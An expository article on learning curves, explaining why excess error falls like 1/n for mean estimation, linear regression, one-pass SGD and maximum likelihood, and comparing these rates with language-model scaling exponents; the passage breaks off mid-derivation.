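# Power-law error curves: why linear regression and VC classes learn at a rate of one over sample size, and how large-model curves compare

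## Sample size, excess error and the exponent of a learning curve

In machine learning, a learning curve shows how a method's error on new data changes as the number of training examples, $n$, grows. Statisticians have derived this curve for many standard problems, such as fitting a straight line or estimating a probability. In many of them, the avoidable part of the error is proportional to $1/n$, so doubling the data halves it. Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, also improve with data in a regular way, but far more slowly. Comparing the two requires care about what goes on each axis, because the error of a single method on a single dataset can fall like $1/n$, like $1/\sqrt{n}$ or exponentially, depending on what one measures.

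### What the curve plots

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of the subject, start from a training set $S_n$ of $n$ examples, all drawn independently from one fixed source. A learning method $A$ turns the set into a predictor. A loss function scores each prediction, and the predictor's risk $R$ is its average loss over the new examples that the source might produce. The risk depends on which $n$ examples happened to turn up, so the definition averages it over all training sets of that size:

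$$\bar R_n = \mathbb{E}_{S_n}\big[R(A(S_n))\big].$$

The learning curve plots this average against the sample size $n$. For language models, $n$ is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), usually written $D$.

Most learning curves level off above zero error. No model can reliably predict a fair coin toss or which of several reasonable words a writer will choose next, so some error, called the irreducible error, would remain even with unlimited data and an ideal model. A restricted model adds error that more data cannot remove, as when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship. The excess error is the amount by which a predictor's error exceeds that of the best predictor in the comparison class, which here is the best straight line.

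Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the study that produced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, write these parts out separately. Their formula for the loss of a language model with $N$ parameters (adjustable numbers) after training on $D$ tokens is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible error, which they estimate at 1.69 nats per token. The term in $N$ is the amount by which the error of the best possible model of that size exceeds $E$, and the term in $D$ is the error added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. For a model of fixed size, $E + A/N^\alpha$ is the floor and $B/D^\beta$ is the excess error.

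When the excess error is close to $c\,n^{-b}$ for some constant $c$, the curve follows a power law with exponent $b$. A rate of $1/n$ means an exponent of one.

### Estimating a mean

The simplest example with all of these quantities is estimating a true value $\mu$ from $n$ instrument readings. Each reading equals $\mu$ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the estimate is the average of the readings. Variances of independent terms add, so the sum of the readings has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. Because the noise has mean zero, this is exactly the expected squared error of the estimate, so the estimate is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

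With $\sigma = 2$, an estimate from 100 readings is about 0.2 away from the truth, so its squared error is about 0.04. With 400 readings, the distance halves to about 0.1 and the squared error falls to a quarter of its earlier value, about 0.01. A "root-$n$ rate" and a "$1/n$ rate" can therefore describe the same estimate, because squaring a quantity doubles its exponent. Much of the apparent speed of the classical $1/n$ results comes from squaring the error.

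The average can also serve as a prediction of the next reading. The new reading carries fresh noise, independent of everything in the average, so the expected squared error of the prediction is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The noise in the new reading accounts for the irreducible $\sigma^2$, and the excess error is $\sigma^2/n$.

### Three ways to score a prediction

Squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and outcome, is the usual loss when the outcome is a number. For labels, the simplest choice is zero-one error, which is one for a wrong label and zero for a right one, so its average is the misclassification rate. Language models use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what occurred. If a model gave probability one quarter to the word that came next, its loss on that word is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats.

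A biased coin shows how much the choice of loss matters. Suppose heads comes up 60% of the time and the only data are $n$ past flips. The observed frequency of heads misses 0.6 by about $0.49/\sqrt{n}$. Using that frequency as the predicted probability of heads typically gives an excess log loss of about $1/(2n)$, because log loss, like squared error, grows with the square of a small miss. Zero-one error depends only on which side one bets on, and the bet is the best possible whenever heads leads in the sample. The chance that tails leads falls exponentially with $n$, from about 2 in 100 after 101 flips to below 1 in 10,000 after 401.

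*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) generalizes the first two rates. For virtually any model with a fixed, finite number of parameters and more data than parameters, absolute error in the estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and any loss that is locally quadratic at its minimum shrinks like $1/n$. The argument uses the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of $n$ independent quantities typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. On Hutter's account, the $1/n$ rate for log loss does not depend on any special property of logarithms.

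### Reading the exponent off a plot

Taking logarithms of $e(n) = c\,n^{-b}$ gives

$$\log e(n) = \log c - b \log n,$$

so a power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the slope of the line is $-b$. Two points are enough in principle. If the excess error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 while the sample grows from 1,000 to 8,000, then $b = \log 2/\log 8 = 1/3$.

In practice, people estimate the exponent by fitting a line through the logarithms of several points. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) did this for an image classifier trained on 900 to 9,000 pictures. It found an exponent of about 0.62 for the misclassification rate and 0.58 for log loss. Fitting the power law directly to the errors, without taking logarithms, changed the results by up to 8%. The two methods weight the points differently,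 and neither is obviously right.

When the exponent is $b$, halving the excess error requires a sample $2^{1/b}$ times as large.

| Exponent $b$ | Data needed to halve the excess error | Data needed to cut it tenfold | Excess error left after doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 50% |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 100 times | 71% |
| 1/3 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 79% |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times | 93% |

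A small difference in $b$ therefore makes a large difference in the data required. At the exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for language models, halving the excess error takes about 12 times as much data. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used curves of this kind to estimate how much extra data particular applications would need to reach target error rates. The estimates ranged from 33 times for speech recognition to 971 times for character-level language models, and the paper attributed the high figures for language to small exponents.

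These calculations assume that the power law holds over the whole range, which it seldom does. The same work sketches three regions of a curve. With very little data, a model does no better than a good guess. Error then falls as a power law, and finally levels off at the irreducible error. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) also found the early region, across several domains, before the power-law region. A slope measured partly in the guessing region or the flat region will be too shallow.

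### What happens when the floor is left in

An experiment yields total loss, and the floor has to come out before the slope means anything. Suppose the true curve is $L(n) = E + c\,n^{-b}$, with $E$ standing for whatever floor applies, and someone plots $L$ itself on logarithmic axes. Differentiating gives the slope at any point:

$$\frac{d\log L}{d\log n} = -b\,\frac{L-E}{L}.$$

The apparent exponent is the true exponent multiplied by the fraction of the loss that is excess. This fraction shrinks as the sample grows, so the apparent exponent is furthest below the true one at large sample sizes, where measurements take the most resources.

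Predicting the next instrument reading is an extreme case. The total loss is $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$, and its log-log slope is $-1/(n+1)$. The curve therefore appears to have an exponent of 0.09 at ten readings and 0.01 at a hundred. The excess error, $\sigma^2/n$, has an exponent of one throughout, so a curve that looks slow may be a fast one with a high floor.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found a milder version of the same effect in real measurements. They fitted loss against model size, where the same arithmetic applies, for six language models from the open Pythia family, with and without a constant floor. Omitting the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. They add that such omissions can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two, and that a correct power law for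 total loss should bend on a log-log plot. A straight line on such a plot is therefore a reason to check how its author treated the floor.

Subtracting the floor requires knowing it very accurately. Far along the curve the excess is a small difference between two much larger numbers, and an estimate of $E$ that is slightly too high makes the remaining curve drop sharply. One usually has to fit the floor and the exponent together, and a higher floor with a steeper exponent can match a short stretch of data about as well as a lower floor with a gentler one. A decent fit over one factor of ten in data is therefore weak evidence for any particular exponent. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) keeps the floor in its formula but recommends reporting the error at one chosen sample size together with the local sensitivity to more data, since small changes in the measurements affect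 those two numbers less. Viering and Loog find that a power law with a floor often fits well in studies that compare candidate formulas, though in one set of 121 datasets an exponential curve was the best fit more often.

### Learning curves and training curves

The horizontal axis causes as much confusion as the vertical one. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that calling a curve "exponential" or "power-law" is meaningful only if one states what the curve is a function of. The term "learning curve" comes from psychology. Hermann Ebbinghaus described such curves in an 1885 book on memorising nonsense syllables, and the English term appeared in 1903, according to Viering and Loog. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt used it to describe progress during the training of the perceptron, an early neural network, and many practitioners still use it that way.

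Viering and Loog use the name "training curve" only for that second kind of plot, which follows one model through one run. A learning curve requires a fully trained model at every sample size. In a training curve, the run may use the same examples many times, and the model's training is incomplete at every point before the last.

The two nearly coincide under two conditions. The first is that the run uses each example only once. The number of steps is then proportional to the number of examples, and, as Hutter notes, the curves of error against data, steps and computation are stretched copies of one another. The model also makes its first predictions on each batch before training on it, so the loss on that batch is a fair test. Hoffmann and colleagues rely on this when they treat smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss. Large text collections meet the condition only roughly.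 Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, though Wikipedia made up only about 1% of the mix.

The other condition concerns the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes to the model. Under the common cosine schedule, the rate starts high and shrinks smoothly towards a planned stopping point, and much of the final improvement comes from the shrinking. Halfway through a long run the rate is still high, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to stop there. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (Apte, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) shows this gap in a model of 772 million parameters. After 31 billion tokens of identical data, a run scheduled to end at that point reached a clearly lower loss than one scheduled to last twice as long. A learning curve read off a single cosine run therefore overstates the loss at small samples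 and exaggerates how much the later data helped.

One remedy is to train a separate model for every sample size, but this takes a lot of compute. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) tested a method that needs less. It holds the learning rate constant and, at each training length of interest, branches off a short final phase in which the learning rate falls to zero. The branches closely matched separate runs with cosine schedules. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) adopted a schedule of this type, partly to compare checkpoints at several scales.

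Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, dropped the final phase as well and instead averaged the model's parameters over recent steps. For a model with 150 million parameters, the loss in one such run stayed within about 0.005 of that in separately tuned cosine runs as the data grew eightfold, with no example repeated. At least at the small scales they tried (their larger model had 300 million parameters), the training curve from such a run can serve as a learning curve for most purposes.

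The correspondence fails when training data is repeated. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to single-pass runs, then used it to predict the loss of longer runs that repeated the same text, counting every repeated token as new. The observed loss was higher than predicted, and each additional pass widened the gap by more than the previous one. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, objects that the formula uses a single symbol for both the examples a model has seen and the distinct examples available. Only the number of distinct examples corresponds to the $n$ of classical theory.

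## Linear regression with a fixed number of coefficients

Estimating a mean from $n$ noisy readings is linear regression with one coefficient, and its excess error is exactly $\sigma^2/n$. With $p$ coefficients, the excess error is close to $\sigma^2 p/n$ once $n$ is well above $p$. Much of learning theory has only bounds, but regression has exact formulas, which also hold when $n$ is barely larger than $p$ and the $1/n$ rule is badly wrong.

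Each training example pairs an input $x$, which is a list of $p$ numbers, with a response

$$y = \beta^{*}\cdot x + \varepsilon .$$

The $p$ true coefficients $\beta^*$ are unknown, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ whatever the input. If the model has an intercept, one of the $p$ inputs is always 1. Least squares chooses the coefficients $\hat\beta$ that minimize the sum of squared differences between predictions and responses in the training set. These coefficients are unique when $n\ge p$ and no input in the sample is a linear combination of the others.

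### One unit of variance for each fitted direction

Suppose first that the new responses are measured at the same $n$ inputs as the training set, as when an experimenter repeats trials at the same doses. Statisticians call this a fixed design.

The $n$ responses form a vector in $n$-dimensional space. The prediction vectors for all possible coefficients form a $p$-dimensional subspace. Least squares picks the point in this subspace nearest to the responses, which is their perpendicular projection. The true values $\beta^*\cdot x_i$ also form a vector in this subspace, so projection does not change them. The error in the fitted values is therefore the projection of the noise.

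The noise vector has $n$ uncorrelated components, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and this remains so if one rotates the axes. Rotate them until the first $p$ axes lie in the subspace. Projection then keeps the first $p$ components and deletes the other $n-p$. The expected squared length of what remains is $p\sigma^2$, and dividing by the $n$ points gives the excess error per prediction:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat\beta\cdot x_i-\beta^{*}\cdot x_i\big)^2=\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}.$$

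Each coefficient adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected excess error, however strongly the inputs are correlated. With one coefficient and a constant input, this is the expected squared error of the sample mean.

The $n-p$ deleted components are the training residuals, so the average training error is $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$, which is below the noise variance $\sigma^2$. At $n=p$ the training error is zero because the fitted surface passes through every noisy training point.

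### New inputs

In most applications the inputs are new as well, and the sample may happen to vary very little in a direction in which new inputs vary a lot. One coefficient and no intercept are enough to show the effect. The error in the estimated slope is $\sum x_i\varepsilon_i/\sum x_i^2$, which for given inputs has variance $\sigma^2/\sum x_i^2$. If inputs have an average square of 1, the excess error on a new input is

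$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum x_i^2}\right].$$

The sum has expected value $n$ but fluctuates around it, and unusually small sums raise the average reciprocal by more than unusually large ones lower it. The excess error is therefore larger than the $\sigma^2/n$ it would be if the sum always equalled $n$. For example, if the sum were equally likely to be $n/2$ or $3n/2$, the average reciprocal would be about $1.33/n$. For inputs from a standard normal distribution, the exact excess error is $\sigma^2/(n-2)$.

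The same thing happens with $p$ coefficients, where the inverse of a $p\times p$ matrix replaces the reciprocal. When the inputs are Gaussian (jointly normal) with mean zero, the expected excess error of least squares is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1}\qquad (n\ge p+2),$$

and correlations among the inputs make no difference. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, credit this calculation to Leo Breiman and David Freedman, who published it in 1983. At $n=p$ and $n=p+1$ the expected error is infinite.

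### Why no method does better in the worst case

For a fixed input distribution and noise level, the minimax risk is the lowest expected excess error that any method can guarantee, whatever the true coefficients are. Mourtada (2020), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that least squares attains this risk exactly for every input distribution that puts no probability on any hyperplane through the origin, so no other method can have a faster worst-case rate for these distributions.

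The proof compares least squares with ridge regression, a variant that adds a penalty on large coefficients. If the true coefficients come from a normal distribution centred on zero and the noise is also normal, ridge regression with a suitable penalty has the lowest average error of any method. A method's worst-case error is at least as large as its average error, so ridge's average error is a lower bound on every method's worst-case error. As the distribution of coefficients spreads out without limit, the best penalty shrinks to zero and ridge's average error rises to exactly the error of least squares.

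Mourtada also found a bound that holds for every input distribution: no method has a worst-case excess error below

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p+1}.$$

The argument uses leverage, a standard measure of how much one data point influences its own fitted value. If one raises the response at $x_i$ by one unit and refits, the prediction at $x_i$ rises by the leverage $\ell_i$, which lies between 0 and 1. In a sample of $n+1$ points,

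$$\ell_i = x_i^{\top}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}x_jx_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}x_i .$$

Given the $n$ training inputs and a new input $x_{n+1}$, the excess error of the prediction at $x_{n+1}$ is $\sigma^2\,x_{n+1}^{\top}S^{-1}x_{n+1}$, where $S$ is the sum of $x_jx_j^{\top}$ over the training inputs only. By the Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse of $S+x_{n+1}x_{n+1}^{\top}$, this equals $\sigma^2\,\ell_{n+1}/(1-\ell_{n+1})$, where $\ell_{n+1}$ is the leverage of the new input among all $n+1$ inputs. The expected excess error is therefore the average of a simple function of one leverage.

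The average leverage itself follows from a count. Adding up all $n+1$ leverages gives the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a matrix multiplied by its own inverse. That product is the $p\times p$ identity matrix, so the leverages always sum to $p$. All $n+1$ inputs come independently from the same distribution, so each has the same expected leverage, and it must be

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{n+1}]=\frac{p}{n+1}.$$

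The function $\ell/(1-\ell)$ is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average leverage. The average leverage is $p/(n+1)$, which gives the bound $p/(n-p+1)$. For a constant input, every leverage is exactly $1/(n+1)$, and the bound holds with equality, giving the familiar $\sigma^2/n$. For Gaussian inputs, the leverages vary a little, which only changes the denominator from $n-p+1$ to $n-p-1$, so Gaussian inputs are nearly the easiest possible. Uneven leverages make the problem harder because a few points then determine much of the fit, and their noise does not average out.

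The bound concerns the worst case over coefficients. Someone who knows in advance that the coefficients are small can do better by shrinking the estimates towards zero. But when the true relationship is linear and the noise variance is constant, the error of least squares is the same at all values of $\beta^*$, so its worst-case curve is also its curve on each individual problem.

### How the curve settles to exponent one

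With ten coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the formulas give these excess errors.

| Sample size $n$ | Same inputs again, $p/n$ | New Gaussian inputs, $p/(n-p-1)$ | Lower bound for any inputs, $p/(n-p+1)$ | Local exponent, Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.909 | 2.22 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.345 | 0.323 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.112 | 0.110 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 1.01 |

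The last column is the negative of the Gaussian curve's slope on logarithmic axes, $n/(n-p-1)$. Doubling the sample from 20 to 40 cuts the excess error to less than a third, whereas a $1/n$ curve would only halve it. A line through the first and last rows would have an exponent of about 1.2, although the true limit is 1, because measuring too close to $n=p$ makes the exponent too large. Failing to subtract the floor makes it too small.

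For large samples, the excess error relative to the noise depends mainly on the number of examples per coefficient. With $n=2p$ the excess error is about as large as the noise, and reducing it to a tenth of the noise takes about 11 examples per coefficient. Viering and Loog cite several other theoretical results in which the ratio of dimension to sample size is the essential quantity. Mourtada notes that the large-sample form of the Gaussian formula, $\sigma^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ with $\gamma=p/n$, also holds for many non-Gaussian inputs whose coordinates are independent. Real features are seldom independent, and for them it is safer to treat the formula as a lower limit on the worst-case error.

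### Zero noise

Without noise, each example gives an exact linear equation in the $p$ unknown coefficients, and $p$ independent equations determine them. The excess error is therefore zero from $n=p$ onwards, rather than falling as $1/n$.

Below that point many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. A common rule is to take the one with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm fit. For independent standard normal inputs, setting the noise to zero in the formula of Belkin and colleagues gives an expected error of

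$$\Big(1-\frac{n}{p}\Big)\|\beta^*\|^2 ,$$

where $\|\beta^*\|^2$ is the sum of the squared true coefficients. With ten coefficients, five examples leave half of the original error, nine leave a tenth and ten leave none. On logarithmic axes this curve bends downward ever more steeply and then drops off the plot. (Classification differs here: even with error-free labels, the worst-case error for a class of finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that plays a role like that of $p$, falls only as about $1/n$.)

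Real data usually contain noise, partly because analysts seldom measure everything that matters. Belkin and colleagues show that features left out of the regression act as additional noise in the Gaussian model with independent features. Suppose twenty such features of equal importance determine a response exactly, and an analyst records ten of them. Half of the variance in the response then behaves as noise, and the error on new data follows the usual curve with $\sigma^2$ equal to that half.

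### A true relation that is not linear

When the true relation is curved, the error of the best linear predictor is part of the floor. The excess above the floor still falls as $1/n$, but with a different constant. Under conditions on the moments of the data, Catoni (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian bounds for the Gram matrix and least squares regression*, obtained the exact leading term $C/n$, where

$$C=\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{residual})^2\times\|\tilde x\|^2\big].$$

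The residual is the gap between the response and the best linear prediction, and $\tilde x$ is the input rescaled so that its component in every direction has an average square of 1. The theorem replaces any excess error above an extremely high cap with the cap itself, since rare samples could otherwise make the expectation infinite. The average of $\|\tilde x\|^2$ is $p$, so if the residual is independent of the input, $C$ equals $\sigma^2p$. If large residuals tend to occur at extreme inputs, $C$ is larger.

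For example, let $x$ be standard normal and let $y=x^3$ exactly, and suppose we fit a line through the origin. The best slope is 3, and the average squared residual is 6. Multiplying that average by $p=1$ would give an excess error of $6/n$, but computing $C$ gives $42/n$. The excess error is larger because the line misses $x^3$ by the most at extreme values of $x$, where the points also have the highest leverage. Even without noise, the learning curve has a $1/n$ tail, and it is seven times as high as independent noise of the same size would produce.

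The constant $C$ can also be smaller than $p$ times the average squared residual. Catoni constructed an example in which inputs take one of two lengths with equal probability and the noise is inversely proportional to the length. When one length is three times the other, $C$ is 36% of that product, and a more extreme ratio can bring the percentage arbitrarily close to zero.

Nonlinearity may also delay the $1/n$ regime. In Mourtada's upper bounds, the relative correction to $\sigma^2p/n$ is of order $p/n$ when the true relationship is linear and of order $\sqrt{p/n}$ when it is not. Because these are only upper bounds, the correction may shrink faster on a given nonlinear problem.

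### Degenerate and heavy-tailed inputs

If a yes-or-no feature is present in one example out of a hundred, a sample of 100 misses it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Such a sample contains no information about the feature's coefficient, so if that coefficient could be arbitrarily large, so could the error on a new example that has the feature. Mourtada proved that the minimax risk is infinite at every sample size when inputs fall on a flat slice of the input space with positive probability, as they do here.

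With 1,000 examples, the chance of missing the feature is only about 4 in 100,000. For a coefficient of limited size, the expected error from missing it falls exponentially with $n$, so the $1/n$ term dominates again. The infinite risk still means that any guarantee for such data must depend on the size of the coefficients. With an unlimited supply of ever rarer features, the problem is different and error falls more slowly.

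Mourtada's guarantee holds for coefficients of any size, but it requires that inputs rarely fall close to a hyperplane. After rescaling, the probability that an input lies within distance $t$ of any hyperplane must shrink at least as fast as some power of $t$. This condition alone gives an error of order $\sigma^2p/n$ once $n$ is a large enough multiple of $p$. If the fourth moment of the input's length is also bounded, the result gives the exact leading constant. Independent features with bounded densities satisfy the first condition, so ordinary continuous measurements usually meet it.

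Heavy-tailed inputs, in which a few extreme values account for much of the variation, tend to change the constant and increase the sample size needed before the error falls as $1/n$. Catoni gives an example that takes ordinary regression data and sets the inputs and responses in most rows to zero. If 99 rows in 100 are zero, predictions for those rows are correct, and the average squared residual falls to $\sigma^2/100$. But only $n/100$ rows contain information about the coefficients, and the excess error remains about $\sigma^2p/n$. Relative to the average squared residual, the excess error is a hundred times larger than the usual $p/n$. The exponent is still one, but the sample must contain many times $100p$ rows before the curve follows that rate.

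### The error peak near $n=p$

The Gaussian formula gives an infinite error at $n=p$, but the minimum-norm fit has a finite error when there are fewer examples than coefficients. As $n$ approaches $p$ from below, adding data therefore makes predictions worse. Researchers call this sample-wise double descent because the error falls, rises to a peak near $n=p$, and then falls again.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, worked through the case of independent standard normal inputs. Gradient descent started from zero, if run to completion on a fixed training set, reaches the minimum-norm fit. For $n<p$ its excess error is approximately

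$$\Big(1-\frac{n}{p}\Big)\|\beta^*\|^2+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n}.$$

The first term is the noise-free error, which falls steadily as the data cover more directions. The second term comes from the noise and grows without limit as $n$ approaches $p$.

Nakkiran's example has 1,000 coefficients whose squares sum to 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before the peak, the excess error is lowest at about 900 examples, where the exact version of the formula in Belkin and colleagues gives 0.19. At 990 examples it gives 1.11, which is nearly six times as large and worse than the excess error of 1 from predicting zero for everything. After the peak, the error falls to 0.10 at 1,100 examples and 0.01 at 2,000. Averages over 50 simulated training sets closely followed the predicted curve.

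When there are about as many examples as coefficients, the error is large because the sample barely covers some directions. Suppose the fit already has 999 of the 1,000 examples. The next input has a squared length of about 1,000, but on average only 1 of that lies outside the span of the earlier inputs. The fit has to pass exactly through the new response, including its noise, and can do so only by changing the coefficients along this small component, so the change has to be large. With far fewer examples than coefficients, a modest change is enough because each new input has a large component in an unused direction. If there are far more examples than coefficients, the fit no longer passes through every point and the noise averages out.

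Some fits at $n=p$ can be useful even though the expected error is infinite. With one coefficient and one example, the estimate is $y/x$, and the expectation is infinite only because $x$ is occasionally very close to zero. However, these rare cases do not fully explain the increase in error. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error near the peak and, under certain assumptions, confirms the rise by comparing confidence intervals at different sample sizes.

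Physicists had seen the peak long before the term "double descent" existed. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) trace it to a 1989 experiment by F. Vallet and colleagues on learning curves of minimum-norm regression, and to a 1990 theoretical analysis by Manfred Opper and colleagues. They also note that some other linear methods, such as the support vector machine, improved steadily in the same kinds of experiment.

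Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty removes the peak, as Belkin and colleagues note, citing work by Trevor Hastie and others. The penalty prevents the enormous fitted coefficients that an exact fit to the noise would require. When the true coefficients are bounded in size, the peak is therefore caused by fitting the data exactly. If the true coefficients can be arbitrarily large, no method can avoid the peak in the worst case, because Mourtada's minimax risk for Gaussian inputs is also infinite at $n=p$.

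### One-pass stochastic gradient descent

Large models do not solve for their coefficients exactly. They learn by stochastic gradient descent, which takes one example (or a small batch) at a time and nudges the coefficients to reduce the error on it. For linear regression the update is

$$\beta_t=\beta_{t-1}+\gamma\,(y_t-\beta_{t-1}\cdot x_t)\,x_t ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. Whether a run that uses each example only once keeps the $1/n$ rate depends largely on what one does with the sequence of estimates.

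Estimating a mean is again the simplest case, with a single input that always equals 1. Each update moves the estimate a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the latest reading. The influence of old readings fades, so at a constant learning rate the estimate never stops fluctuating, and its variance settles at $\gamma\sigma^2/(2-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.1$ this is about $0.053\sigma^2$, so even after a million steps the estimate is only as accurate as a plain average of 19 readings.

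Averaging the successive estimates fixes this. Adding up the updates from the first step to the last and rearranging gives an exact identity for the average of $\beta_0,\dots,\beta_{n-1}$:

$$\bar\beta=\bar y+\frac{\beta_0-\beta_n}{\gamma n}.$$

The averaged estimate is the ordinary sample mean $\bar y$ plus a correction, and the square of the correction shrinks like $1/n^2$. For large $n$, the excess error is therefore $\sigma^2/n$ at any stable learning rate.

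Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, proved the general result for $p$ coefficients. Let $R^2$ be an upper limit on the squared length of the inputs. For any constant learning rate below $1/R^2$, the averaged estimate has an excess error of order $1/n$, and at $\gamma=1/(4R^2)$ it is at most

$$\frac{4}{n}\Big(\sigma\sqrt{p}+R\,\|\beta_0-\beta^{*}\|\Big)^2 .$$

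They define the risk as half the squared error, so their constant is half as large. The first term inside the brackets comes from noise and yields the familiar $\sigma^2p/n$, up to a constant factor. The second comes from starting away from the best coefficients.

The result was new because it does not depend on how little the inputs vary in their least variable direction. According to *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014), theorists had known since 1983 that the best general rate for stochastic gradient methods is $1/\sqrt n$, improving to $1/(\mu n)$ if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount $\mu$ in every direction. Strongly correlated features make $\mu$ tiny, so the second guarantee becomes nearly useless. Squared loss avoids this problem because its gradient is linear in the coefficients, so the long-run average of the fluctuating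 estimates is exactly $\beta^*$. For logistic regression and most other losses, Bach and Moulines found that the average converges to a point slightly off the optimum, typically at a distance of order $\gamma^2$.

The starting error can still distort the curve for a long time. In the example of the mean with $\gamma=0.1$, suppose the first guess is off by $10\sigma$. After 1,000 steps, the starting error contributes about $0.01\sigma^2$, ten times as much as the noise, and the two contributions are equal only after about 10,000 steps. Between these points, the curve falls faster than $1/n$. Discarding the first 100 estimates before averaging almost eliminates the starting error, because by then it has shrunk by a factor of about 40,000.

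*Settling the Burn-in Gap* (Zhao, Li and Gu, 2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds for this kind of tail averaging with many coefficients. Discarding the early steps makes the starting error shrink exponentially when the run is long enough to learn every direction. A direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda$ takes roughly $1/(\gamma\lambda)$ steps to learn, so with $\gamma=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.001$ it takes about 10,000 steps. If slower directions remain, random variation in the inputs transfers some of the starting error into them during the early steps, and discarding those steps does not remove it. In a two-coefficient example from the paper, the remaining error falls only as the inverse square of the number of averaged steps, which is still faster than the noise term. With a fixed number of coefficients, a long enough run learns even the slowest direction and the $\sigma^2p/n$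 rate follows, but if the number of useful features is unlimited, some directions always remain unlearned.

An alternative to averaging is to decay the learning rate exponentially during the run. *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average* (2025) reports a 2022 result by Jingfeng Wu and colleagues that this gives the final estimate an error similar to that of the averaged one. Both approaches take little computation. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) compares averaged one-pass training with a standard iterative method that uses the whole dataset at every step. For convex problems, the two reach comparable accuracy in the same number of steps, and each one-pass step takes about $1/n$ as much computation.

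## Probability models fitted by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a model that outputs probabilities. It picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, which is the same as minimizing the average log loss on the training set. Least squares is the special case of a regression whose noise is normal with known variance $\sigma^2$. Log loss then equals squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant, so an excess squared error of $\sigma^2p/n$ becomes an excess log loss of $p/(2n)$, which does not depend on the noise level. For large samples, the same formula holds for almost any smooth model.

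### Where $p/(2n)$ comes from

Let $f_\theta(z)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to an outcome $z$, and suppose for now that the data really come from the model, with parameters $\theta^*$. The excess log loss of some other setting $\theta$ is

$$K(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_{\theta^*}(z)-\log f_\theta(z)\big],$$

also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero at $\theta^*$ and never negative, so its slope at $\theta^*$ is zero and its Taylor expansion starts with the quadratic term:

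$$K(\theta)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}J\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

The matrix $J$ holds the second derivatives of the expected loss, so it measures how steeply the bowl around $\theta^*$ curves in each direction.

The training loss forms a slightly different bowl, with its lowest point at the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$. At $\theta^*$ the training loss has a slope $g$, which is the average of $n$ independent vectors, one per example. Each has mean zero, because the expected loss is flat at $\theta^*$. Statisticians call the covariance matrix of one such vector the Fisher information, $I$, and the covariance of the average is $I/n$. The training bowl has nearly the same curvature as the true one, so its slope reaches zero where

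$$g+J(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\approx0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \hat\theta-\theta^*\approx-J^{-1}g .$$

Each parameter's estimation error therefore has a variance of order $1/n$. Putting this error into the quadratic formula for $K$ gives $\tfrac12 g^{\top}J^{-1}g$, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\,K(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\operatorname{tr}(IJ^{-1})}{2n}.$$

When the model is correct, $I$ and $J$ are equal. To see why, differentiate $\log f$ twice:

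$$\nabla^2\log f=\frac{\nabla^2 f}{f}-(\nabla\log f)(\nabla\log f)^{\top}.$$

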